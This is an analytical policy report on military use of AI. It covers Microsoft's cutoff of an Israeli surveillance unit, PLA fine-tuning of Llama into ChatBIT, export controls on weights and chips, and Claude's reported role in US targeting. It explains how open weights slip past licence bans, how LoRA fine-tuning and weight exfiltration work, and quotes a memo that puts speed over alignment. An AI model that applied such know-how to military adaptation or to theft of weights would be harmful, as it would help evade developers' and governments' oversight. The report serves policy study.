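In the June report, Microsoft promises stricter review of national security contracts before signing, periodic checks afterwards, better training and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. It also promises closer oversight of security clearances abroad. This may be important because an employee with an Israeli clearance may learn what a project is for and be legally unable to tell headquarters. According to the leaked records, only Microsoft staff with clearances could oversee the cloud services at one highly classified Israeli unit.

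### Can a supplier enforce a norm?

Microsoft withdrew services from a military at war without an order from any court or government. It relied on its standard terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The norms for autonomous weapons would not have applied, because storage and translation are not weapons and Israeli officers formally approve the targets. Microsoft could cut off the services because it ran the servers, whereas Anthropic cannot shut down a Claude model that the Pentagon has installed. Under an "any lawful use" clause, Microsoft would have had to show that the surveillance was illegal, and Israel denies that it was.

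But Microsoft did not act until more than three years after the engineers started work. Microsoft says it did not know about the surveillance, while one Israeli source thought the purpose was obvious to anyone who heard that the unit had run out of room for audio files. Either way, Microsoft was presumably billing the ministry for the storage all along. The second review used company records that had also been available in May. Since then, reporters had told Microsoft which unit, data and country to look at, which they could do only because insiders had leaked information to them.

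The grounds for the cutoff were also narrow. Smith did not mention airstrikes, and Microsoft has never said it found evidence that Unit 8200 used the recordings to plan them. A supplier that does not read its customers' files can still notice an enormous archive from its own billing records and emails, but these will rarely show that a particular call led to a particular strike. Microsoft's privacy rule therefore makes a ban on mass surveillance much easier to enforce than a ban on targeting. The rule also protects hospitals and opposition parties that keep files on Azure. A military contract could give an independent inspector access that Microsoft's own staff do not have.

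It is unclear whether Microsoft's terms prohibit targeting. In May 2025 Microsoft said they barred using its services "in any manner that inflicts harm on individuals or organizations", followed by a phrase about effects "prohibited by law". If the legal qualification does not apply to the first part, the terms would bar any army from using Azure to plan an attack. The June 2026 report describes the same terms without that passage and gives mass surveillance as its example of a forbidden use. Neither document specifies whether translated intercepts may inform an airstrike.

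European law may have given Microsoft a stronger reason to act than its own principles did. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that human rights laws in France and Germany could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. IHRB considers the servers' location in Europe the most important factor, because it exposed the company to EU regulation. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties has since complained to Ireland's data protection regulator that the processing "facilitated war crimes". Unlike Microsoft, a regulator can compel a company to produce evidence, but it loses much of that power when the data moves to Israel. Amazon and Google agreed to build data centres there partly to keep government data away from foreign regulation.

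The decision hurt Microsoft's business in Israel. By August 2026, its image there was at a low and government bodies were replacing its products, according to Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026). That could discourage rivals from taking a similar step. Still, both sides reportedly want to renew the Defence Ministry's contract at the end of 2026, on a smaller scale. Madhyamam's *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide* describes a software licence deal that runs until 2027, so there may be more than one agreement. Any renewal would be an early test of the stricter pre-contract review that Microsoft has promised.

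## Open-weight models in foreign militaries

Microsoft could cut off an Israeli unit because it ran the servers that held the unit's data. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot cut off users this way, so it has to rely on the licence that comes with the download. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, built a military tool from one of them.

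### ChatBIT and the evidence for it

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report published in November, brought the tool ChatBIT to wide attention. Its six makers had already described it in a Chinese defence journal in June. Two of them worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, and the others at two civilian universities in Beijing.

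In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) set out to build a model that could answer questions about military intelligence from public sources. They thought existing models invented too many facts for this work. They took LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online.

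ChatBIT's makers then compared it with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that other researchers had built from the same Llama model. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measures count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. They are a poor test of accuracy, because an answer that gives a missile's range as 300 kilometres instead of 3,000 shares almost all its words with the correct one. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) repeats one of the makers' own examples, in which ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not.

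Reuters wrote that ChatBIT outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. Cheung's account shows that the 90 percent figure was a claim about Vicuna. ChatBIT's small lead over Vicuna in military vocabulary is weak evidence of general ability, so it does not show that ChatBIT came close to GPT-4.

The reports also disagree about the base model. Reuters calls it Llama 2 13B and dates it to February 2023, but Meta introduced the first LLaMA that month, and Zhang and colleagues use the name LLaMA. The version matters because any legal claim of breach depends on the terms that came with the copy the researchers used. According to Cheung, Meta first released Llama for research and non-commercial purposes.

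Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called the 100,000 dialogues used to fine-tune ChatBIT "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or word fragments, that developers use to train most models. She was right to doubt that the fine-tuning added much, but the comparison is a little unfair because ChatBIT also inherited what Llama had learned from about a trillion tokens.

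Nobody has shown that the PLA put ChatBIT into service. Its makers mentioned no deployment and wrote that they would explore strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions "in the future". Neither they nor China's Defence Ministry answered Reuters' questions.

### Why the ban did not stop it

Meta's terms prohibited using its models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", but the researchers did not need Meta's help.

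Once a model's weights are public, a foreign military can get a copy from someone who has already downloaded them, so refusing downloads to military addresses achieves little.

Fine-tuning took little computing power. Cheung describes a common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which avoids retraining the whole model. LLaMA-13B stores much of what it has learned in large tables of numbers, many of them with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns. One such table, *W*, has about 26 million entries. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and trains two thin tables, *B* with 5,120 rows and, say, 8 columns, and *A* with 8 rows and 5,120 columns. The adapted model then uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. Together, *B* and *A* have about 82,000 entries, or 0.3 percent as many as *W*, so a small laboratory can train them.

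Finally, the researchers could run the resulting model on a closed network. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes MilChat, an assistant that gives military personnel information about enemy equipment without an internet connection. Its makers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-7B-Chat with LoRA. The original model's developer cannot monitor or update such a system. ChatBIT is publicly known only because its makers chose to publish their work.

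Other Chinese researchers used Llama for work closer to combat. A team at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defence group, used Llama 2 to choose the general settings for jamming enemy radar while another program made moment-to-moment adjustments. Cheung reports that the combination raised the jamming strategy's score by about 25 to 31 percent in a simulation. A team at Norinco, a state arms manufacturer, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises.

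### What a licence can still do

Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers". The label fits for a military institute in Beijing, since an American court is unlikely to make the Academy of Military Science pay damages. It fits less well for a company with property or customers in the developer's own country.

The American contractor Scale AI built Defense Llama from Meta's model and trained it on military doctrine, humanitarian law and Pentagon policy, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). Scale benefited from Meta's decision in late 2024 to open Llama to American defence work. Without that permission, Meta could easily sue a firm like Scale, and a Pentagon buyer would not want a product that its supplier had no right to sell.

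Some Chinese suppliers could fall between these two cases. DataExa, a company in Xiamen, lists PLA commands among its clients. In a 2023 press release, it said that it had built its "Tianji" military model on a platform that includes Llama, according to *Artificial Eyes*, a report by the security firm Recorded Future (Haver, 2025). If DataExa opened an office in California, Meta could sue it there and use the press release as evidence. Meta would still have to show that the product DataExa sold to the PLA included Llama, because the platform also offers other models.

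A licence can also express a norm, and Meta's was for a time the only rule that clearly prohibited ChatBIT. The Geneva talks concern weapons, and ChatBIT, which answers questions about foreign laboratories, is not one. In September 2024 Lieutenant General He Lei, a former deputy head of the Academy of Military Science, called for UN restrictions on AI in warfare. Cheung thinks this call contradicts the academy's work on Llama, but a state can support limits on weapons and still want a better research assistant. Meta's norm lost some of its force when the company exempted American defence. A Chinese or Indian officer could agree in principle with a ban on all military use, but a ban that exempts the developer's own side is closer to a sanction.

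### The move to DeepSeek and Qwen

Meta's terms became less important to the PLA in early 2025, when it turned to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It first appeared in a procurement document from the PLA or the defence industry in February. By late May, Haver had found more than 150 references to DeepSeek, though some came from the same documents. She found significantly fewer to Qwen or to ChatGLM, a model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI.

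*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of documents requesting DeepSeek-based tools over about six months. The PLA's procurement site publishes around 25,000 notices a day, so this is a tiny share. Private companies won most of the contracts.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 analysis by McFaul and Bresnick, describes requests for a wide range of work. One unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison. Another buyer wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and included "intelligent attack". Another buyer requested a DeepSeek model for propaganda and "psychological attack".

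In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. "DeepSeek-70B" probably refers to a model that DeepSeek made by training one of Meta's Llama models on answers from R1. If so, the laboratory was still using Meta's work, but through a Chinese company.

A State Department spokesperson told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped Chinese military and intelligence work and would probably keep doing so. Procurement notices alone cannot prove that DeepSeek helped willingly, because a contractor can download the weights and build a product without telling the company. Proving it would require other evidence, such as a contract with DeepSeek or records that it sent engineers to help.

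### Notices and fielded systems

Most of the public evidence shows what the PLA wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 as a guide to its "priorities and ambitions". A request does not prove that the PLA received or used the system. In November 2024, for instance, the PLA sought AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, but Reuters could not find out whether it received them.

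| Case | Model | Type of evidence | How far it got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatBIT | LLaMA-13B | Research paper | Comparison with Vicuna; no known deployment |
| Radar jamming | Llama 2 | Research paper | Simulation |
| Intelligence model from a Norinco institute | ChatGLM | Patent, granted in May 2025 | Design |
| Command of unmanned vehicles | DeepSeek | Procurement request | Outcome unknown |
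| Norinco P60 vehicle | DeepSeek | Public unveiling in February 2025 | Display; no known use by troops |
| Public-source intelligence model from the company TRS | DeepSeek | Supplier's annual report | Supply to PLA universities, according to TRS |
| Aircraft research at a fighter design institute | DeepSeek | Statement by a senior engineer | In use by his team |

The most convincing evidence of actual use comes from offices and universities. TRS's customers reportedly include the PLA's National Defense University, but Haver warns that suppliers have reason to exaggerate what their products can do. The P60 is closer to battlefield use, and NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* describes it as a vehicle that can carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Even if that description is accurate, the phrase "powered by DeepSeek" does not specify whether the language model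 steers the vehicle or only interprets orders.

PLA researchers have also raised doubts about DeepSeek's models. Researchers at the army's artillery and air defence academy wrote that R1 is too large for small autonomous platforms and that V3 sometimes gives dangerous tactical advice, such as over-aggressive target assignments. They also reportedly called V3 the more compact model, although the full versions are the same size. Others complained of unreliable response times and of tests too small to be conclusive. Cheung and Lau conclude that adoption "remains nascent", although some pilot projects have begun.

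These criticisms show that restraint can come from within a military when no supplier can impose it. An officer who wants a person to check every target has to persuade his own command, and the risk of striking the wrong target gives the command a selfish reason to listen.

### India, NATO and Ukraine

Other militaries have also adapted civilian models, as China's has. MP-IDSA, an Indian defence institute, concludes in *Generative AI and Military Applications* that armed forces have mostly chosen an open model and fine-tuned it, because building one from scratch costs too much and takes so long that commercial models would be far ahead by the time it was finished. The institute notes that the Indian Navy is experimenting with Samvaad.ai, a chatbot that searches large collections of data, but does not link it to a particular open-weight model.

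NATO research groups have also studied language models. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one group assessed commercial models for military work and warned of invented facts and political bias. The paper also cites a view that armed forces must develop their own models if they want to adopt the technology fully, partly to protect sensitive information. Open weights offer a compromise between that view and the Indian institute's concern about cost, because a small ally can keep its own secrets and the model on its own computers without paying for the original training.

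Ukraine's digital ministry gets Daybreak from OpenAI, which can withdraw it. An open-weight model on a Ukrainian army server would keep working even if the army had a dispute with the supplier or lost its internet connection. But the supplier could not monitor how the army used the model, which would be a drawback for anyone worried about how the army chose its targets.

### The dispute over open release

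Opponents of releasing weights argue that it arms adversaries for free. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, considers models that anyone can modify a significant security risk and Llama's ban on military use hard to enforce. President Biden had already warned in his October 2023 executive order on AI that users could remove a model's safeguards. A developer that keeps its weights private can at least close an adversary's account once it identifies the user.

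Foreign militaries can also reach closed models. Haver found a 2024 patent application in which a PLA institute discussed using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo service to fine-tune a model. She also found a tender in which a state shipbuilding institute asked for an "OpenAI interface", and she thinks it probably wanted OpenAI's technology. The tender is weaker evidence, because many other models accept requests in OpenAI's format. McFaul and Bresnick add that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories reportedly trained their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. Keeping the weights private makes this copying harder but does not prevent it.

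Defenders of open release reply that China has comparable models of its own. A December 2024 patent application from the Academy of Military Science, home to two of ChatBIT's makers, treats Llama, ChatGLM, Qwen and another Chinese model as alternatives for the same task. Without Llama, ChatBIT's makers could probably have used one of the Chinese models, perhaps with some loss of quality. The Chinese models have since improved. Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, and developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

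This reply is persuasive for models that are no better than China's own, which now include most older American releases. It does not justify publishing an American model that is well ahead, because the PLA, like everyone else, would gain the entire lead on the day of release. A developer deciding whether to publish should therefore compare its model with the best Chinese one, rather than assume the release will do little harm because earlier ones did.

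Openness also helps those who defend against the PLA. American researchers can download the DeepSeek models that Chinese units are asking for and look for inputs that confuse them. A unit's fine-tuned copy will differ from the public one, but some weaknesses may survive. According to Cheung and Lau, some PLA analysts fear adversarial manipulation and data leaks because parts of the DeepSeek ecosystem are open. In response to ChatBIT, Pentagon spokesman John Supple said that open models have benefits and drawbacks and that the department would keep watching competitors.

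### How long a restriction lasts

A developer that keeps its weights private denies a rival military a capability only until an open model matches it and the military adopts that model. The delay is the lag between closed and open models plus the time the military takes to adopt the open one.

Chinese models' lag behind Western ones and the delay between a model's release and its military use both seem to be getting shorter. Luong finds that Chinese laboratories have narrowed the gap with the leading Western models despite a serious shortage of computing power. The ChatBIT paper appeared 16 months after Meta introduced LLaMA, while the first military documents that named DeepSeek appeared a month after R1. This comparison overstates the change, because a finished experiment takes longer than a purchase request. But a contractor that has already built a system around one open model can often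 replace it with the next in weeks.

For illustration, if open models trailed the frontier by eight months and a military needed another four to adopt one, a restriction would hold for a year, half the length of the agreement Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in 2025. If the lag fell to four months and adoption took two, the restriction would hold for six months.

The lag between open and closed models also varies by task. An open model may match a closed one at translating intercepted messages long before it can run a cyber operation. A military that lacks chips may also be unable to run the largest open models at full speed. The delay on the hardest tasks could therefore be much longer than the average lag implies.

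The value of a delay depends on how others use it. A one-year delay would give software companies time to repair flaws found by a restricted cyber model before hostile states had an open model that could find them. It would do much less to keep language models out of targeting, because a military can build its targeting system with a weaker open model now and install a better one later. The developer also can't recall the weaker model. The PLA will still be able to run LLaMA-13B long after Meta has stopped supporting it.

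## Export controls on model weights

Meta could only forbid the Chinese military to use Llama, but a government can punish anyone who sends a controlled item abroad without permission. In January 2025 the United States added the weights of the most advanced models to its list of controlled items. It abandoned the rule four months later without enforcing it. In November 2026 it removed the weights from the list and tightened its controls on the chips used to train and run models.

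### The list, the threshold and the licence

Dual-use export controls cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list of controlled items. Each entry describes an item and usually sets a technical threshold. Entry 3A090, for example, covers chips with a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 4,800 or more, as well as some weaker ones. Nvidia's H100, which is commonly used to train AI, has a TPP of about 16,000. An exporter whose product meets the threshold checks whether the destination requires a licence and, if so, applies to BIS for one unless an exception applies.

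Other rules depend on the customer. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. This applies even if the chips go to the company's office in Dubai. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

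Under end-use rules, an exporter who knows that an item will help make chemical weapons, or will go to Chinese military intelligence, may need a licence even if the item is not on the control list.

Export controls suit chips because somebody has to manufacture and ship every one. Smugglers and front companies still get some through, but obtaining a chip doesn't let them make copies of it.

### Why weights are an odd item to control

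Model weights are stored as files that can fit on a portable drive. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A developer that sends someone a copy still has the original, and the recipient can easily make more copies. BIS worried that after a single diversion "it would be difficult to prevent further dissemination across the world".

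A foreign user may not need a copy of a model's weights, because an officer abroad can send a prompt to a server in Virginia and read the answer while the weights stay on the server. BIS used to advise that a company providing computing capacity in this way exports nothing, because it sends the user no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

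The recipient can also retrain the copy, so a licence for weights describes only the version the developer sent, whereas a licensed machine tool will work in much the same way five years later. An inspector could not tell from the weights whether the recipient was keeping a promise of civilian use.

### Entry 4E091

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations. Exporting these weights to any country required a licence. BIS would normally approve applications for 18 allied countries and refuse the rest. However, companies based in those 18 countries could receive the weights without a licence if they met certain security conditions.

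| Transfer | Treatment under the 2025 rule |
| --- | --- |
| Closed weights above the threshold, to a French company | No licence if the company met the security conditions |
| The same weights, to a Polish or Indian company in its own country | Licence required; BIS would normally refuse |
| The same weights, to a Chinese company | Licence required; BIS would normally refuse |
| Closed weights less capable than the best open-weight model | No licence |
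| Published weights, whatever their size | No control |
| Answers from a model on an American server | No new restriction |

The rule also applied to models trained abroad if the developer used chips that fell under American export law. Almost all advanced chips do, so a French developer could have needed permission from the US government to send its own model to India.

Under the exemption for published weights, a developer that could not get a licence to put its model on a Polish bank's servers could still lawfully publish the model for everyone, including the People's Liberation Army. BIS defended the exemption by arguing that open models were less capable than closed ones and benefited small companies and safety researchers. It knew of no open model above the threshold at the time and promised to keep monitoring the risk.

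Entry 4E091 was legally in force for 22 months, longer than most accounts suggest. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until May 15. On May 13, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, though it had only planned a formal notice at that point, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025). BIS formalised the rescission on November 19, 2026.

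Industry had objected from the start, although mostly to the chip controls in the same rule. Jason Oxman, who leads a technology trade group, warned that those controls could "fragment global supply chains", according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*.

### What 10²⁶ operations measures

A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

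training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are, for this purpose, the weights. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is a little over a third of the threshold, so 4E091 would not have covered the weights even if Meta had kept them private. Meta would have needed to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

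By the same formula, training LLaMA-13B, which Chinese military researchers adapted into ChatBIT, took about 8 × 10²² operations, or about 1/1,300 of the threshold. Their fine-tuning added almost nothing to that total.

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that this is the wrong measure of military danger. They point to Ukraine, whose forces run models about 1,000 times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. They also describe Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training a model to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Such a model could help sink a ship, and training it would take a tiny fraction of the computing used to train Llama.

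These examples show that compute cannot serve as a general measure of military value. They are a weaker objection to 4E091, which BIS wrote for other dangers, such as a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons or carries out advanced cyberattacks. A small model that recognises ships can do neither, and no plausible rule on weights would stop a navy from training one. BIS also described compute only as "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance.

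The proxy has a more serious weakness, even for language models: compute tracks performance when a model's architecture stays fixed, as BIS noted, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. If the operations needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2025 could be matched with a quarter of that in 2027. BIS partly allowed for this by exempting closed models that were no better than the best open one, which would have raised the threshold for control as open models improved. But the exemption could only release models from control, so it would not have covered a dangerous model trained with compute below the threshold.

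Training compute has practical advantages as a threshold for export controls. A developer sets its computing budget before training begins, so it knows early on whether the rule will apply. Tests of what a model can do come later, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. Compute use is also difficult to hide in the largest training runs, which take thousands of chips for months.

Gupta and Reddie would instead define weaponisation by intent and demonstrated capability, measured with regularly updated tests. Their definition includes any system with an immediate capability to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, regardless of what its developer intended. It would cover a small targeting model that 4E091 did not, but it would apparently also cover a general coding assistant that can find and exploit software flaws. Licensing officers would still need to decide which of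 the assistant's millions of users were a concern.

Training compute and test results work better together than alone as criteria for export controls. A government could use compute to choose which large models to test, then use the results to decide which ones need a licence. Small military models would need a separate rule based on their purpose.

### From weights to rented chips

After the 2023 chip rules, companies in China could not buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The November 2026 rule is aimed at this rental business.

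Under the rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another restricted country. That is the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. If a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, the law presumes the exporter knows. Operators that already rent this much capacity to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

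The new threshold is far lower in practice than the one for weights. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak for this kind of work, 750 of them would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. They could repeat the training of LLaMA-13B in about three days. The new threshold therefore affects companies that fine-tune or run models as well as those that train them from scratch.

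The rule removes 4E091, but models can still affect whether chips need a licence. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also applies when a data centre's customer is based elsewhere but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. If a firm in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to run a model for a company in Shanghai, the supplier of those chips may need a licence. By contrast, no list entry now covers an American developer that sends the Shanghai company a copy of its weights, although end-use rules may still apply.

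The rule is in force but may not survive in this form, and BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. BIS had previously urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access but has not passed. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the law. BIS now also maintains that its 2023 rule already covered cases in which a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, and it advises violators to report themselves. Companies that relied on BIS's earlier advice about computing services have good reason to contest this.

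Policy on direct chip sales, by contrast, has loosened. In December 2025 the administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200-class chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue, as Gupta and Reddie recount. A January 2026 BIS rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, provides for case-by-case review of such exports.

Neither the 2025 rule nor its replacement lists a model's answers as a controlled item. This leaves distillation, which means copying a model through its answers, largely outside export control. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $10,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. The buyer needs no weights and hardly any of the provider's chips. The provider can forbid distillation in its terms and close suspicious accounts. A government could require providers to verify their customers and report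 unusual bulk requests, but controlling the answers themselves would be harder because they look like any other text.

### Military end-use rules, munitions lists and Wassenaar

The older end-use rules avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on a model's size. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that when BIS dropped the 2025 framework, it emphasised these catch-all controls in a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. The same approach could stop an American company from sending a small closed model to a Chinese military laboratory.

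However, an end-use rule works only if the exporter knows, or should know, who the end user is. An exporter could easily identify DataExa, the Xiamen company that listed Chinese military commands among its clients, but would struggle to identify a new firm with no website. The rules also do not restrict published weights, because American export law generally does not control published technology and software.

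Munitions lists are stricter. The US State Department controls items on the US Munitions List, most of which were designed for military use. A model fine-tuned on targeting data might belong on that list. The State Department also controls "defense services", which include helping foreigners use a listed item, so its rules could apply to a company that let a foreign army use such a model remotely.

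Putting general-purpose frontier models on that list would cause trouble for almost everyone else. A hospital in Warsaw that wanted to run a model on its own computers, so that patient records stayed there, would need American approval to install it and might need approval again to share the system with another hospital. Export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. AI laboratories would therefore have to apply for licences for their many foreign researchers or keep them away from the weights. The 2025 rule avoided this by exempting employees of companies based in the United States and the 18 allied countries.

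Until 1996 the American government treated strong encryption software as a munition, and American companies sold weakened versions abroad while foreign competitors offered better ones. The government then moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list. Frontier models are harder to copy than encryption methods, so strict controls on their weights would have a better chance of working, but they would give allies the same incentive to buy elsewhere. Even the milder 2025 rule would have put 19 of NATO's 32 members, including Poland, outside its group of favoured countries.

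International agreement would make it harder for buyers to go elsewhere. The Wassenaar Arrangement, established in 1996, has 42 member states that agree on common lists of munitions and dual-use goods and apply them through their own laws. Its decisions require consensus, so Russia, which is a member, could block adding model weights to the lists. China, which produces most of the leading open-weight models, is not a member.

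Rules on cyber-capable models could also repeat a problem Wassenaar had when it tried to control hacking tools. In 2013 its members added software that delivers or controls "intrusion software" to the control list. Security researchers objected that the wording could stop them from sharing details of flaws across borders so that others could fix them. The members added exemptions for this work in 2017.

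### Stolen weights

Export licensing does not prevent the theft of model weights. Someone who broke into a server could copy the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B in less than two hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, the theft would take more than a week, which would give its security staff time to notice. The cap would barely affect ordinary users, because the capped connection could still carry roughly 300,000 tokens of answers a second. Developers can also limit how many employees have access to the weights.

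BIS made security a condition of its 2025 exception for allied companies because every copy abroad is another target. The conditions did not apply to a model on its developer's own servers in California, since that model had not been exported. The 2025 rule could therefore require a French cloud company to protect its copy of an American model while leaving the developer to decide how well to protect the original. Closing this gap would take a domestic security requirement, which could cover frontier weights whether or not they are exported.

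## Human judgment when language-model agents support planning and strikes

Export controls affect which armed forces can obtain a frontier model, but not how they use it in war. The main US standard for that use is still the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09. This standard is easy to apply when an officer chooses a target and fires, but much harder when an officer approves a plan that software took forty steps to produce.

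### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

Claude entered military operations as part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which puts satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in pictures, draw boxes around possible targets. A user can pick a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Claude has supplied the system's language functions. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, said language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, draft courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections.

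Officials have confirmed less than this. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign in Iran that began on February 28, 2026, said on March 11 that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". By then they had hit more than 5,500 targets. He promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but did not name any system, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said that AI did the initial screening of data so that analysts could focus on verification, according to Jewish World Review's *War Games*.

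The clearest official link to Claude is a passage that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes from the memorandum justifying Anthropic's designation. In it, Emil Michael complained that the company's leaders had questioned the use of their technology "in our warfighting systems" during active operations. The passage confirms that Claude was in those systems but does not name the operation or describe what Claude did.

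The details come from newspapers that relied mostly on unnamed sources. Three people familiar with Maven told the Washington Post that it was providing real-time targeting and target prioritisation in Iran, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran*. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", as quoted in Olson (2026), *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* The Guardian reported that Palantir's system recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. That report describes Palantir's system as a whole, so it does not establish that Claude assessed the legal grounds.

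Less is known about Claude's role in Venezuela. According to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (Hiebert, 2026), Claude was reportedly key to the raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro in early January. CSIS says only that the military reportedly used Claude through an unspecified Palantir system.

American forces struck about 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. No public account shows how many of those targets Claude helped to find, or whether it proposed any that analysts and vision models had missed. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* points out that AI has been part of American targeting for nearly a decade, and that the scale and pace were new in Iran. A preliminary investigation found American forces responsible for mistakenly bombing a school on February 28, according to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*. Nobody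 has publicly shown that a language model contributed to the mistake.

### The plans for agents

The Department of War (2026) set up seven priority projects in its strategy memorandum of January 9. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result.

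The memorandum prioritises speed, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend). It lists testing and certification rules among the possible "blockers" and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so the board could apparently waive its requirements too. The memorandum also calls for the latest models to be in service within 30 days of their public release. The public text does not mention human judgment, though its classified annex might.

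Officials were more careful when they launched the network on June 25. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The department says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promises to test it rigorously. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses include "predictive targeting", with people in supervisory roles.

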